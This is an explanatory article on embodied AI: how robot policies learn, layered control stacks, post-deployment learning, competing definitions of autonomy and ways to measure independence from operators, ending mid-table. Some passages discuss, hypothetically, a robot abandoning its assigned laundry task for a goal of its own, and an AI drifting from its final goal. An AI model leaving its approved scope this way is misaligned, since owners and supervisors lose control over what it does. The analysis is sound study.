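# Whether AI systems in physical bodies can learn and act on their own, and which autonomy thresholds matter

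## How a learning robot works, and what the question asks

Embodied AI means AI systems that sense the physical world and act on it through a robot, a vehicle or some other machine. Examples include delivery robots, self-driving taxis and humanoids that load dishwashers. *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports that researchers have not agreed on what the related term "physical AI" covers. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing label for an evolution of ordinary robotics.

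Engineers used to write code specifying how a robot should move. Increasingly, they train a neural network on examples and practice instead. In Helix 02, a model for humanoid robots, a single trained network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code for controlling the body, according to *Introducing Helix 02*, published by the manufacturer, Figure. Nobody wrote the rules that such a network follows, so nobody can check them line by line, and engineers learn what the robot will do largely by running it. This raises the worry that a robot that keeps learning might one day act outside its approved scope, meaning the tasks, places and conditions for which people designed, tested and authorised it.

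### The policy

A learning robot chooses its next actions using a policy, a learned function that takes in what the robot senses and the instruction it has been given. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the policy as π(A | o). The observation, o, consists of images from one or more cameras, an instruction in ordinary language, and the state of the robot's body, such as its joint angles. The output, A, is a short sequence of future movements, which roboticists call an action chunk. The robot carries out the chunk, takes a new observation and runs the function again.

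Most current policies act only on the latest observation. If the camera turns away from a cup, the robot has no record of where the cup was unless its designers have added a memory. Running a policy also doesn't change its parameters (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts), so a robot may work all day and finish with exactly the ones it started with.

For a long time researchers trained a separate policy for each robot, task and setting. To build a vision-language-action model, or VLA, they instead take a network already trained on a large body of images and text from the web and train it further to output robot movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2 introduced the term VLA in 2023. It expressed movements as text tokens, the units in which a language model writes, so that knowledge from the web could carry over to physical control. RT-2's largest version had 55 billion parameters,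 ran on cloud computers and produced one to three actions a second, far too slow for a robot hand to catch a slipping glass. Later models are mostly smaller, at three to seven billion parameters, and output whole chunks of movements. One of them, Physical Intelligence's π0, computes a chunk in 73 milliseconds on a single graphics card and can control a robot at up to 50 steps a second.

### How training shapes it

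Training usually starts with imitation learning. A person controls the robot at a distance (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training then adjusts the network until, given the same images, it outputs roughly the same movements. Fifty demonstrations have been enough to teach an inexpensive two-armed robot a narrow skill. A general-purpose model needs far more data. Kadam and Parsa put π0's training data at about 10,000 hours, and some developers now add thousands of hours of video filmed from a person's viewpoint.

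Imitation has two weaknesses, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) give in *π*0.6* as the reason for going beyond it. First, errors compound. If the gripper lands a centimetre to the left of anywhere a demonstrator put it, the next image looks slightly unlike the training data, the next movement is slightly worse, and the robot can drift into situations that no demonstration covers. Second, a policy that only copies people can at best match them.

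In reinforcement learning, the robot learns from a numerical score, called a reward, instead of an example to copy. The robot tries the task and receives a reward. An update then makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Formally, training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over a whole attempt. This is difficult because the informative reward often arrives only at the end. If a robot makes 300 movements and then drops the cup, it is hard to tell from the reward which movement was the mistake.

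A common answer is to train a second network, the value function, to estimate how much reward is still to come. The advantage of an action is how much better things went than expected. It equals the reward collected over the next few steps, plus the value afterwards, minus the value before. Amin and colleagues scale their value function from −1 to 0, where 0 is a finished task and lower numbers mean more time remaining. As an invented example, suppose the value is −0.50 as the hand approaches the cup, and the next few steps bring a reward of −0.05 for the time they take. If the grasp succeeds and the value rises to −0.35, the advantage is −0.05 − 0.35 + 0.50, or +0.10. If the cup tips over and the value falls to −0.60, the advantage is −0.15. Their method trains the policy on both good and bad attempts, with an extra input that marks which actions had higher advantages. That input can then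 be set to make the policy produce the better kind of action.

This method still involves people. Someone labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and expert operators can take over mid-task to demonstrate a correction. The term "reinforcement learning" refers to a way of updating a network and doesn't indicate how much human help the robot had.

Trial and error on real hardware is slow and breaks things, so many developers train the policy in a simulator and then transfer it to the physical machine. Figure trained Helix 02's balance controller this way. The network learned to reproduce over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments. The environments varied at random, a technique called domain randomization. A policy that learns to stay upright under many slightly inaccurate versions of physics is more likely to stay upright in the real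 world.

A model trained in simulation may not behave as intended in the physical world. Perlo and colleagues describe this "reality gap" as persistent and count it among the sources of accidental injury. Figure reports direct transfer from simulation to its robots, but that claim concerns whole-body motion and balance, which is a different problem from handling wet crockery.

The last stage is usually fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on data from the particular robot or job. Kadam and Parsa report that one improved fine-tuning recipe raised the score of a VLA called OpenVLA from 76.5% to 97.1% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for comparing models. They also review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene, so a high score after fine-tuning is little evidence that a robot will work in another kitchen.

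### One instruction, three layers

A humanoid needs slow deliberation and very fast reflexes, and one network rarely supplies both. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, describe the common solution as a stack of three systems, numbered from the top down. Helix 02 follows it:

| Layer | Receives | Puts out | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Camera images and language | The next step, in coded form | Slowest of the three |
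| System 1 | System 2's code, cameras, touch, body state | Target positions for every joint | 200 times a second |
| System 0 | Joint targets, body state and motion | Commands to the motors | 1,000 times a second |

Suppose a person tells such a robot to put the cup in the sink. System 2 matches the words to the scene and breaks the job into steps: walk to the table, pick up the cup, carry it to the sink, let go. It doesn't have to plan every step at once. *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (2026) reproduces the prompt for one such planner, made for a service robot in a home-navigation test. Under this prompt, the model must plan exactly one next action, wait for the robot to carry it out, and then plan again. The prompt also lists the permitted actions and includes a field for flagging that the robot needs an answer from a person.

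Once the step is "pick up the cup", System 1 computes a target position for every joint, from the legs to the individual fingers, without footstep instructions from the person or System 2. It updates these targets 200 times a second as the view changes. When the robot's fingers hide the cup from the cameras in its head, cameras in the palms still show it, and fingertip sensors detect forces as small as three grams. System 0 issues about five motor commands for each new set of targets. As the arm lifts the cup and the robot's weight shifts, System 0 adjusts the rest of the body to keep the robot from falling.

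Different layers also handle different faults. System 0 responds if the robot is shoved, and System 1 responds if the cup slips in its hand. If someone has already taken the cup away, only System 2 can respond sensibly, by searching, asking or giving up. In this example, the person set the goal of getting the cup into the sink, and all three layers provide the means of achieving it.

Papers use these labels differently. Huh and colleagues drop the middle VLA and have a general-purpose vision-language model call up ready-made skills such as grasping and opening drawers. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) also has three systems, but its additional "System 3" predicts how the scene will develop and evaluates progress. In *HODAgent* (2026), System 1 plans motion commands, and System 0 handles everything from generating the detailed trajectory to tracking it. Some VLAs have no separate layers and map images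 to movements in one network.

The design affects what a supervisor can see. In some layered systems, the top model passes down a sentence such as "pick up the cup", which a person could read and veto. Helix 02 instead passes down a string of numbers that only System 1 can interpret.

### Frozen and updated models

So far, the policy has stayed the same after training. *Position* (2026), which argues for letting deployed systems keep learning, calls this "train-then-fix". The developer settles on one set of parameters, and the robot uses it for all future actions, whatever it encounters in service.

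The alternative is post-deployment learning, in which data collected while the robot is in use change its parameters. At one end of the range, a developer can collect recordings, retrain in a data centre every few months and ship a new version. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a tighter loop, in which a fleet of robots pools its experience, a shared policy improves on the pooled data, and the robots receive the improved policy and gather more. *Position* advocates the other end of the range, a learner that decides when and how to update without human intervention.

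A safety test certifies only the version of a robot that was tested, and further learning can make the robot worse at some tasks. In *F4R* (2026), which trains robots on their own failures, one round of updating raised success at putting fruit in a basket from 65% to 100% but lowered success at placing a cup on a coaster from 60% to 50%. A second round raised success on the cup task to 90%. Average success rose after each round, but the first update left anyone who cared only about cups with a worse robot. Perlo and colleagues argue that current rules for robots are poorly suited to continuous learning because it undermines the way regulators test for safety.

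A robot's behaviour can change even when its parameters are frozen, because it may keep a memory outside its policy, such as a map, notes on past attempts or stored images, and act differently as the memory fills. A guarantee that "the model has not changed" therefore does not rule out changes in behaviour. Huh and colleagues' humanoid explored an unfamiliar kitchen, saved what it saw and later fetched medicine from a drawer that was out of view, with no further training of its policy. Memory can also harm performance. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) includes a comparison robot with a frozen policy and a changing memory. In one case, its success rate was 61% over the deployment and 6% in later tests that began from the saved memory. The later tests also used new starting positions, and the comparison rests on a single run, so the memory may not account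 for the whole drop.

### Four questions in one

The question of whether AI systems in physical bodies can learn and act on their own combines four questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

One question is whether the system can act without an operator. Figure reports that a robot running Helix 02 emptied and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 separate actions with no resets or human intervention. If the report is accurate, the robot acted without an operator for one task in one kitchen. This doesn't show whether it can learn, because a robot could do the same with parameters that its makers froze months earlier.

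Whether a robot can learn without a teacher depends on how many demonstrations, labels, corrections and resets people supply along the way. A system can also learn on its own without acting on its own. For example, a balance controller may learn from millions of simulated stumbles that nobody corrects one by one, but in service it still only tracks the targets that another layer sends it.

Can a robot set its own goals? When it chooses to pick up the cup before walking to the sink, it is planning how to reach a goal that the person has already set. Some software comes closer to setting its own goals. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes Voyager, an agent that proposes new tasks for itself, writes code to carry them out and saves the skills that pass a check. However, Voyager plays the video game Minecraft, and its makers instructed it to explore, so the tasks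 it picks serve a purpose that people gave it.

Whether a robot can keep running without people's consent is a separate question from whether it can keep running without their upkeep. An industrial arm with a jammed stop button keeps moving against everyone's wishes, and it doesn't need learning or goals of its own to do so. A robot vacuum cleaner maintains itself in a small way by driving back to its charger, but somebody still pays for the electricity and replaces the brushes. A humanoid that chose its own goals would also depend on people, because it would stop when its battery ran down unless it could reach a charger that they kept supplied with power.

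## What autonomy means for a machine

Engineers usually call a machine autonomous when nobody operates it while it works. Many philosophers, and at least one international standard, reserve the word for something that can also choose or change its own goals. A driverless taxi meets only the first definition, because its passengers choose where it goes.

### Definitions that disagree about goals

The most demanding definition comes from ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), a vocabulary of AI terms published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Under this definition, a system is autonomous if it can change its "intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. Changing either one is enough, so a delivery robot meant for pavements would qualify if it could start using roads without anyone's involvement,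 even if it only ever delivered parcels.

ISO/IEC use a separate term, "automated", for a system that works without human intervention under specified conditions. By that definition, the humanoid that Figure says emptied and reloaded a dishwasher without help was automated. They call a system "heteronomous", the opposite of autonomous, if it operates under the constraint of outside intervention, control or oversight. A driverless taxi is therefore heteronomous if a remote team watches it and can stop it, even when the team doesn't intervene.

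Other organizations include human-assigned goals in their definitions of autonomy. bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a Bavarian research institute, quotes two such definitions. The first comes from Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines autonomy as an unmanned system's own ability to sense, plan, decide and act to achieve goals assigned by its human operators or another system. The second comes from an expert forum of acatech, the German academy of science and engineering. It defines an autonomous system as one that reaches a predetermined goal independently and adapts to the situation, without human control or detailed programming. Under both definitions, a machine that picked a different goal would no longer be acting autonomously.

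bidt notes that the ISO/IEC definition contradicts the others, and asks how a system's "own" goal would relate to people's reasons for building it. People build a laundry robot because they want clean laundry. If it could drop laundry for something else, it would be more autonomous by the ISO/IEC definition and less use to its owner.

ISO's own robotics committee agrees with NIST and acatech. Its *Robotics — Vocabulary* (ISO 8373:2021) defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". The word "intended" leaves the choice of task to people. The robotics vocabulary also defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with "a degree of autonomy", so every robot has some, while the AI vocabulary defines it as an "automation system" that need not have any.

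ISO's draft revision of *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025) keeps the 2021 definition of autonomy and describes an autonomous mode, in which the robot "accomplishes its assigned mission without direct human intervention". It gives the example of a service robot waiting for a command. In a semi-autonomous mode, a person and a program control the motion at the same time, and either may override the other. For example, a collision-avoidance program may override a person's steering. Under these definitions, a robot's autonomy can change from minute to minute. A humanoid may fold towels in autonomous mode, then switch to manual mode when somebody takes over to free a trapped sleeve.

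Other sources use the term even more loosely. In its aviation vocabulary, the British standards body BSI (2024) treats autonomy as a scale of human oversight and control on which every system has a position. It reserves "autonomous operation" for cases where the human is out of the loop. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo found that engineers use "autonomy" so broadly that it can cover a remotely controlled Mars explorer.

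The EU's AI Act uses autonomy to define an AI system but doesn't divide machines into autonomous and non-autonomous ones. Its definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers machine-based systems that are designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and that infer from their input how to generate outputs. Such a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" but doesn't have to, so a robot with frozen parameters and one that keeps learning can both be AI systems under the Act. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, and the definition doesn't specify who sets them.

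ISO/IEC, by contrast, define an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" with varying levels of automation. The EU's AI Act uses "autonomy" instead of "automation", although its *Recital 12* calls for close alignment with the work of international organisations. Classifying a robot as an AI system under the Act therefore does not show whether it can change its goals. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) also advise against applying the Act's definition mechanically, and leave its final interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

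### Kinds of robot autonomy

Research on human-robot interaction often leaves the word "autonomous" undefined. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 papers from four publication venues in the field. Almost half, 238, used "autonomous" only as a label. Another 235 defined the word or implied a definition, and in 178 of those it meant that the robot had no human operator. Only three papers had a definition that concerned the robot's own pursuit of a goal.

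Kim and colleagues distinguish six forms of autonomy. Operational autonomy is the degree to which a robot runs without the involvement of human operators. Intentional autonomy is the degree to which it works towards a goal it represents internally. A robot that wanders at random with no goal has full operational autonomy but no intentional autonomy. In shared autonomy, robot and operator both contribute, as when a person carries a robot vacuum cleaner from room to room and it cleans each room on its own.

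Non-deterministic autonomy depends on how much of the robot's behaviour people leave open before it starts. A robot instructed to go "forward one metre, turn left" has little of it, and one that must find its own route to a destination has more. Cognitive autonomy covers reasoning, decision-making, moral judgement and learning. Physical autonomy includes freedom of movement and the ability to keep going without outside energy. For example, a drone that can recharge itself and fly indefinitely has physical autonomy.

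This taxonomy lets human and robot involvement vary separately. In a swarm of drones, for example, the machines may pursue goals of their own accord while a human operator is also heavily involved. Many numbered scales instead treat the two as shares of a fixed total, so if a person does 90% of the work, the robot does 10%. Separating the forms of autonomy can also explain findings that appear to conflict. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which more autonomy increased people's trust in a robot and another in which it reduced trust. They suggest that one study varied the operator's involvement while the other varied the robot's cognitive abilities.

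The taxonomy is less useful for deciding whether a robot might leave its approved scope. A game-playing robot that selects moves to win has high intentional autonomy, although people gave it the aim of winning. Kim and colleagues respond to the objection that people create every robot and shape what it does by comparing the robot to a grounded child, who is less independent but can still form purposes. The comparison is weak here because the child has wishes that its parents didn't give it, and nothing about the game-playing robot suggests that it has wishes of its own. The taxonomy also puts learning in the same category as moral reasoning, so it doesn't distinguish a robot that learns from one that reasons well with frozen parameters.

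### Whether a machine with designed-in goals can be autonomous

Institutional Robotics' blog post *Autonomy* (2007) summarises the philosopher Pim Haselager's 2005 argument about how roboticists and philosophers differ on autonomy. Roboticists call an agent autonomous if it copes with unpredictable events, under all reasonable conditions, without calling on a designer, operator or controller. The philosophical objection is that this leaves out the agent's reasons for acting. On this view, a truly autonomous agent acts on goals it has chosen, while a robot's goals come entirely from its designers and programmers. Roboticists can set this objection aside, as can philosophers who think free choice is an illusion even in people.

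Haselager took a position between the two, arguing that a system can own a goal it never chose, as long as the goal matters to the system's own success or failure. Such goals arise from homeostasis, in which a body and its control system work to keep conditions such as energy within a workable range. A robot that regulates its own energy would then have a goal of its own, even though it isn't free to ignore it.

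His proposal could rank a vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger above a far more capable taxi that waits for depot staff to plug it in, because the vacuum cleaner would own one goal and the taxi might own none. It is also doubtful how fully the vacuum cleaner owns that goal, since an engineer chose the battery level at which it turns back. Institutional Robotics reports a partial answer, which is to let artificial evolution shape such behaviour so that the programmer doesn't design it. The programmer would still decide to run the evolution and choose what it selects for.

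In *Fully autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2019) defines autonomy more strictly than Haselager does. He finds the roboticists' use of the word "oddly weak" because it assumes the agent has a fixed goal, and he returns to Kant's idea of autonomy as giving oneself the law. In this sense, an agent that cannot change its predetermined goal is not autonomous, however cleverly it pursues that goal.

Totschnig argued against a common view of advanced AI, that a rational agent will never change its final goal. On this view, a robot whose only final goal is to have as much clean laundry as possible would refuse to rewrite that goal to favour tidy bookshelves. It would judge the rewrite by its current goal, and the rewrite would lead to less clean laundry. It would reject any other rewrite for the same reason.

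Totschnig replied that an AI with a general understanding of the world and of itself might well change its final goal as it develops. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020), a response to the full version of his paper, sets out his reasons. A goal such as making paper clips has no exact definition, so the agent's interpretation of it may shift as the agent learns. The agent may also come to hold values and use them to judge whether a goal is worth having. Totschnig claims only that such an AI is possible, and explicitly not that it can be built today.

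Dennis, a computer scientist, accepts that AI systems may change their goals but gives a more ordinary reason. The argument that an agent will protect its goal works only if the agent can perfectly predict the results of its actions, which no agent can do. An agent might therefore change its goal through an action whose effect it didn't foresee. Real systems also take shortcuts to save time or avoid risk, so they don't always choose the action with the highest expected score.

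Dennis disagrees with Totschnig about what full autonomy requires. An AI might have a fixed top-level aim of serving humanity but take up and drop smaller goals, such as making paper clips until there are enough. Totschnig would presumably deny that this AI is fully autonomous, because its top-level aim never changes. Dennis doubts that this follows, and thinks many lay people would call the AI fully autonomous based on its behaviour.

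Much of this disagreement depends on how broadly people describe the goal. A robot told to "keep the flat pleasant" has chosen a means if it decides to wash the curtains. If it was told to fold the shirts and washes the curtains instead, it has changed the end, even though its movements could be identical. When supervising a robot, it is useful to compare what it does with the task people assigned and the scope they approved, preferably written down before it starts. This comparison doesn't settle whether the robot is autonomous in Kant's sense, but it lets people recognise a departure from the task, whether it came from new values, a shifted interpretation or an accident.

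### Four separate properties

The definitions are easier to compare if we name a property for each of the earlier questions about acting, learning, goals and upkeep. The four properties are independent execution, independent learning, goal-setting and physical self-sufficiency. They are distinct from automation, unpredictability and intelligence, which people often treat as signs of autonomy.

Independent execution means carrying out a task set by people without moment-to-moment human control. It overlaps with automation, which bidt describes as handing a human activity over to a technical system. Even simple automated devices, such as fire alarms, act without anyone controlling them. A delivery robot differs because it must handle a wider range of situations, including many that its designers could not list in advance. Neither unpredictability nor intelligence measures independent execution.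 A vacuum cleaner that turns at random is harder to predict than one that follows a sensible route, but it is no more independent of an operator. A system that plans brilliantly but waits for a person to approve every movement has little independent execution.

A system learns independently when it improves or gains skills from its own experience, with few or no human demonstrations, corrections, labels or resets. Automated training doesn't always meet this definition. If a computer retrains a robot every night on corrections that people made during the day, people are still supplying the lessons. Learning can make behaviour more predictable, as when practice helps a robot grasp a cup the same way each time. An intelligent robot isn't necessarily learning, since even a very capable one may have frozen parameters.

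Goal-setting means choosing or changing the goals themselves, not only the means of reaching goals that people set. A timer that starts the vacuum cleaner at nine carries out a decision its owner has already made. A robot that drops a cup into a bin it mistook for a sink behaves unexpectedly but is still pursuing its assigned goal. Greater intelligence does not guarantee goal-setting either. On one view, which Totschnig disputes, even an extremely intelligent agent would keep its original final goal.

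Physical self-sufficiency means obtaining energy, repair and replacement parts without human help. A charging dock automates recharging but not repair. A solar-powered weather buoy might run for years with little or no intelligence and entirely predictable behavior, but it would still need people when its sensors wore out. Self-sufficiency covers more than the energy-related autonomy in Kim and colleagues' taxonomy, because even a machine with unlimited power will eventually stop working without repair.

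### Six machines compared

An airbag acts without human control, but few people would call it autonomous. The table below includes it with five other machines: a robot vacuum cleaner, a robotaxi, a humanoid under continuous teleoperation, a laundry robot that improves with practice, and an imagined robot that swaps its assigned task for another.

The table is based on these assumptions about the machines. The vacuum cleaner saves a map and returns to its dock. The robotaxi drives without an operator in an approved area, while its company updates the software and staff charge and repair the car. The laundry robot photographs each folded shirt, scores the result and updates its own policy, without anyone labeling or resetting its attempts. The imagined robot is told to fold laundry but adopts tidying bookshelves as its goal and does that instead.

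| Machine | Independent execution | Independent learning | Goal-setting | Physical self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag | Yes, for one fixed action | No | No | No |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Yes, on the floors it can reach | Slight, if its map improves its route | No | Slight: it recharges itself |
| Robotaxi | Yes, in its approved area | No | No | No |
| Teleoperated humanoid | No | No | No | No |
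| Laundry robot that improves with practice | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Imagined robot that swaps tasks | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes | No |

The laundry robot learns how to fold, but its designers chose that goal and wrote the score used to judge a folded shirt. If a person had to judge every shirt or untangle every failed attempt, the entry under independent learning would change to "partly" or "no", although the robot might fold just as well. The teleoperated humanoid has none of the four properties, even though it can look like the most capable machine in the table, because the person at the controls supplies the skill.

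The published definitions classify the same machines quite differently. The ALFUS and acatech definitions would produce much the same classifications, though, because both require a system to plan and decide in pursuit of goals that people assigned.

| Machine | Autonomous under ISO 8373? | Autonomous for acatech? | Autonomous under ISO/IEC 22989? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag | Yes, on the wording alone | No: engineers specified its response in detail | No |
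| Robot vacuum cleaner | Yes | Depends on how much of its behaviour programmers fixed | No |
| Robotaxi | Yes | Yes | No |
| Teleoperated humanoid | No | No | No |
| Laundry robot that improves with practice | Yes | Yes | No, unless it can widen its own domain of use |
| Imagined robot that swaps tasks | Not in its new task | Not in its new task | Yes, if it can swap without outside control or oversight |

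Under ISO 8373 and acatech's definition, the robotaxi is autonomous because it does its assigned job without help. The imagined robot is not, because its work on the bookshelves is neither an intended task nor a predetermined goal. ISO/IEC 22989 reverses both classifications. Both robots work with nobody at the controls, so the classifications differ only because the definitions treat goals differently.

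Another weakness of ISO 8373's wording for autonomy is that it covers airbags, which sense a crash and perform their intended task without human intervention, even though nobody would call them robots. acatech's definition excludes airbags by requiring that a system manage without detailed programming. But under that requirement, whether a machine counts as autonomous depends on how engineers built it, so two vacuum cleaners that clean a room equally well could be classified differently.

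ISO 8373 classifies a teleoperated remote manipulator as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. The 2025 draft allows a mobile robot to have remote control in addition to autonomous operation, so a humanoid that can also work alone can remain a robot during teleoperation, even though it isn't acting autonomously.

Under the ISO/IEC definition, learning could matter even if the laundry robot's goal stayed the same. Suppose its designers meant it to fold towels, and it learned through practice to handle a hot iron. If it could then begin ironing without anyone's approval, it would have changed its intended domain of use while still pursuing neat laundry. Getting better at folding towels would not count, nor would ironing that somebody had to authorise first.

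The imagined robot is a clear case only because the description gives its reason for switching tasks. Someone watching a real robot leave the laundry for the bookshelves could not immediately tell whether it had misheard the instruction, treated tidying the shelves as part of a larger assigned job, or set itself a new goal. The robot would have left its assigned task in the first and third cases, but it would have set its own goal only in the third.

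### What "fully autonomous" claims

Kim and colleagues find a reasonably clear meaning for "fully" in only one of their six forms of autonomy. Full operational autonomy means that operators have almost no involvement. A company that calls its robot "fully autonomous" can therefore be right about the operator's role without claiming anything about learning, goals or upkeep. Figure's account of the dishwasher run is a claim of this kind.

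Under ISO 8373, that claim would mean the robot is autonomous in the ordinary sense, but only for the task in question. Under ISO/IEC 22989, it would mean the robot could change its purpose or domain of use with no one able to oversee the change, which few manufacturers would want to advertise or customers would want in their kitchen.

Someone who knows the ISO/IEC definition might mistake the advertisement for an admission that the company has lost control of its product, while someone who learns that the robot is not autonomous in the ISO/IEC sense might wrongly conclude that a hidden operator is steering it. The two claims also require different evidence. The company could support its claim about the dishwasher with an uncut recording and a complete log of interventions, but no number of such recordings could show that the robot was able to replace the job with one of its own choosing.

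## How independence from operators is measured

To check or compare claims of independent execution, such as Figure's about its dishwasher run, people can place a robot on a scale of autonomy levels or record how often someone had to help it and for how long. Levels are easy to use in a law or an advertisement, but records of help give more information, though only if everyone agrees on what qualifies as help.

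### Scales of autonomy

The best-known scale has ten levels. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published it in 1978 in a report on undersea vehicles, and Goodrich and Schultz (2007) reproduce it in *Human-Robot Interaction*, a survey of the field. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers the person a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, at level 9 only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

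These levels differ in who makes a decision and how much the system tells the person about it. A humanoid could load a dishwasher with the same movements at levels 7 to 10, but a supervisor would find it much harder to notice a mistake at level 10. The scale doesn't measure competence or endurance. A robot vacuum that makes all its own decisions would rank near the top even if it got stuck every ten minutes.

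*Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) divides a robot's work into sensing, planning and acting, and bases its levels on who does each part. The person does all three in manual operation, and the robot does all three in full autonomy. Teleoperation and several kinds of shared control fall between these extremes. The framework can therefore distinguish a robot that carries out a person's plan from one that makes the plan itself, even if nobody is controlling either robot while it moves.

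For road vehicles, the usual scale is J3016, published by the standards body SAE International. It classifies systems by which parts of driving they perform and who must respond when they can't continue. At Level 0, a person drives. The system controls either steering or speed at Level 1 and both at Level 2, while the person watches the road. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under set conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system can bring the vehicle to a safe stop without a person's help, and a Level 5 system can drive wherever a human driver could.

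California's law uses this scale. *Order to Adopt*, the current rules from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, covers vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 and requires Level 4 or 5 for testing without a driver. The rules use J3016's term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as certain roads, weather or times of day. A shuttle that circles one business park and a taxi that serves a whole city can both be Level 4, so the level alone doesn't show how wide the domain is. The rules also exclude choosing a destination from the driving task, so even Level 5 doesn't involve setting goals.

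*Levels of Autonomy for Robots*, an online guide that takes its main examples from farming, grades field robots by how long they work between interventions. The targets are five minutes at Level 1, an hour at Level 2, eight hours at Level 3 and three days at Level 4.

As the time a robot can work without human help grows, its operator can move from walking behind it to staying elsewhere on the field, then to overseeing several robots, and finally to leaving the site.

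These levels are rough targets. The guide's table gives eight hours for Level 3, while its text describes Level 3 robots that cope with unusual situations for several days. The highest levels also require other abilities. Level 4 robots must fetch fresh batteries and make minor repairs, a step towards physical self-sufficiency, and Level 5 robots must learn from experience. A robot with frozen parameters that ran for a month without help would fall short of Level 5, even though it needed an operator less than almost any robot on a farm.

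In 2025, the China Institute of Electronics released a national-level standard for grading the intelligence of humanoid robots. China Daily's *First humanoid robot intelligence grading standard released* (2025) describes its five levels, L1 to L5, and its four dimensions: perception and cognition, decision-making and learning, execution and performance, and collaboration and interaction. The standard includes 22 primary indicators for assessing robots. None of the four dimensions is independence from an operator, so a humanoid might score well on balance and conversation but still need human help every few minutes.

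### What a single level hides

Goodrich and Schultz report Miller and Parasuraman's criticism that such scales work best when applied to each subtask separately, and that a single level for a whole job is an average. For example, a hypothetical laundry robot might choose its own grasp and inform its owner afterwards (level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale), start a wash programme only after the owner approves (level 5), and leave the owner to decide which worn-out clothes to throw away (level 1). Its average would be a little over 4, the level at which a computer only suggests an action, although the robot does not work that way in any of the three subtasks.

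Where a robot works can distort the measurement in the same way. Suppose a delivery robot needs help once every ten hours on a university campus and once an hour in a town centre. If it spends half its time in each, it needs help about every 1.8 hours. If its owner moves it to the campus for 90% of its time, it needs help about every 5.3 hours. It then looks almost three times as independent, although its policy and hardware haven't changed.

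ALFUS, the NIST framework, addresses this by rating a system on three axes: the complexity of the task, the difficulty of the environment and its independence from people. The INSYTE chart, a scheme for classifying AI systems, uses eight. Separate axes stop a robot from earning a high rating just by doing something easy, but they don't always produce a ranking. If one robot crosses an empty car park unaided and another crosses a collapsed building with occasional help, which is more autonomous depends on how much weight the assessor gives each axis, and that isn't an engineering question. A buyer who needs a robot for collapsed buildings can compare the relevant scores without an overall ranking.

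### Counting the help

Direct measures avoid some of these arguments by recording what happened. The simplest is the success rate, the share of attempts that meet a stated standard. The rate depends heavily on that standard, including how many fumbles it allows. It also leaves out how serious a failure is, so a robot that drops one shirt in twenty and carries on has the same success rate as one that gets its arm stuck in the washing machine once in twenty attempts.

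A second kind of measure counts interventions per hour or per kilometre. The mean time between interventions is the operating time divided by the number of interventions. *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2004 survey of measures for mobile robots by Fong, Kaber and colleagues, reserves "intervention" for unplanned interactions. Under that definition, emptying a robot's dustbin on an hourly schedule does not count as an intervention. A broader definition covers every takeover, correction, piece of advice and reset, and would give the same robot a much higher intervention rate.

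Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably with nobody attending to it. It can be much shorter than the time between interventions, because a robot may be doing badly before anyone steps in. If a robot mower starts cutting the flower beds after 20 minutes and its owner returns to stop it after three hours, the time between interventions is three hours but the neglect time is 20 minutes. An inattentive operator therefore makes a robot look more independent if it is judged by time between interventions, but doesn't change its neglect time.

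Fong and colleagues also suggested comparing the operator's time with the robot's. In their example, an operator spends five minutes entering a route and the robot then drives successfully for an hour, a ratio of 1 to 12. While that robot drives, the operator could set up 12 others in the same way. Adding the first robot makes 13. This number is the fan-out, or how many similar robots one person can effectively control:

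fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Interaction time is how long the operator spends on one robot each time it needs attention. The formula never gives less than one robot per operator, but real operations can fall below that. Fong and colleagues noted that US military drones of the time, such as the Predator, needed many people for each aircraft.

The formula also assumes that the operator is free during the neglect time, which is true if the robot reliably calls for help. If a person has to watch for trouble, that takes up the time the formula allots to other robots. With an hour between interventions and, say, three minutes for each, the formula gives 21 robots per person. The field-robot guide expects a Level 2 supervisor to handle one or two, because the supervisor must keep monitoring them.

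### From success rates to robots per operator

A small improvement in success can greatly reduce the number of operators a fleet needs. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots that pooled their experience, reports success at packing a phone and its accessories into a box in 95 of 120 trials before the shared learning and 118 of 120 after it. The example below uses these rates and assumes that each attempt takes two minutes and that an operator needs three minutes to fix a failure.

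| | 95 successes in 120 | 118 successes in 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 25 | 2 |
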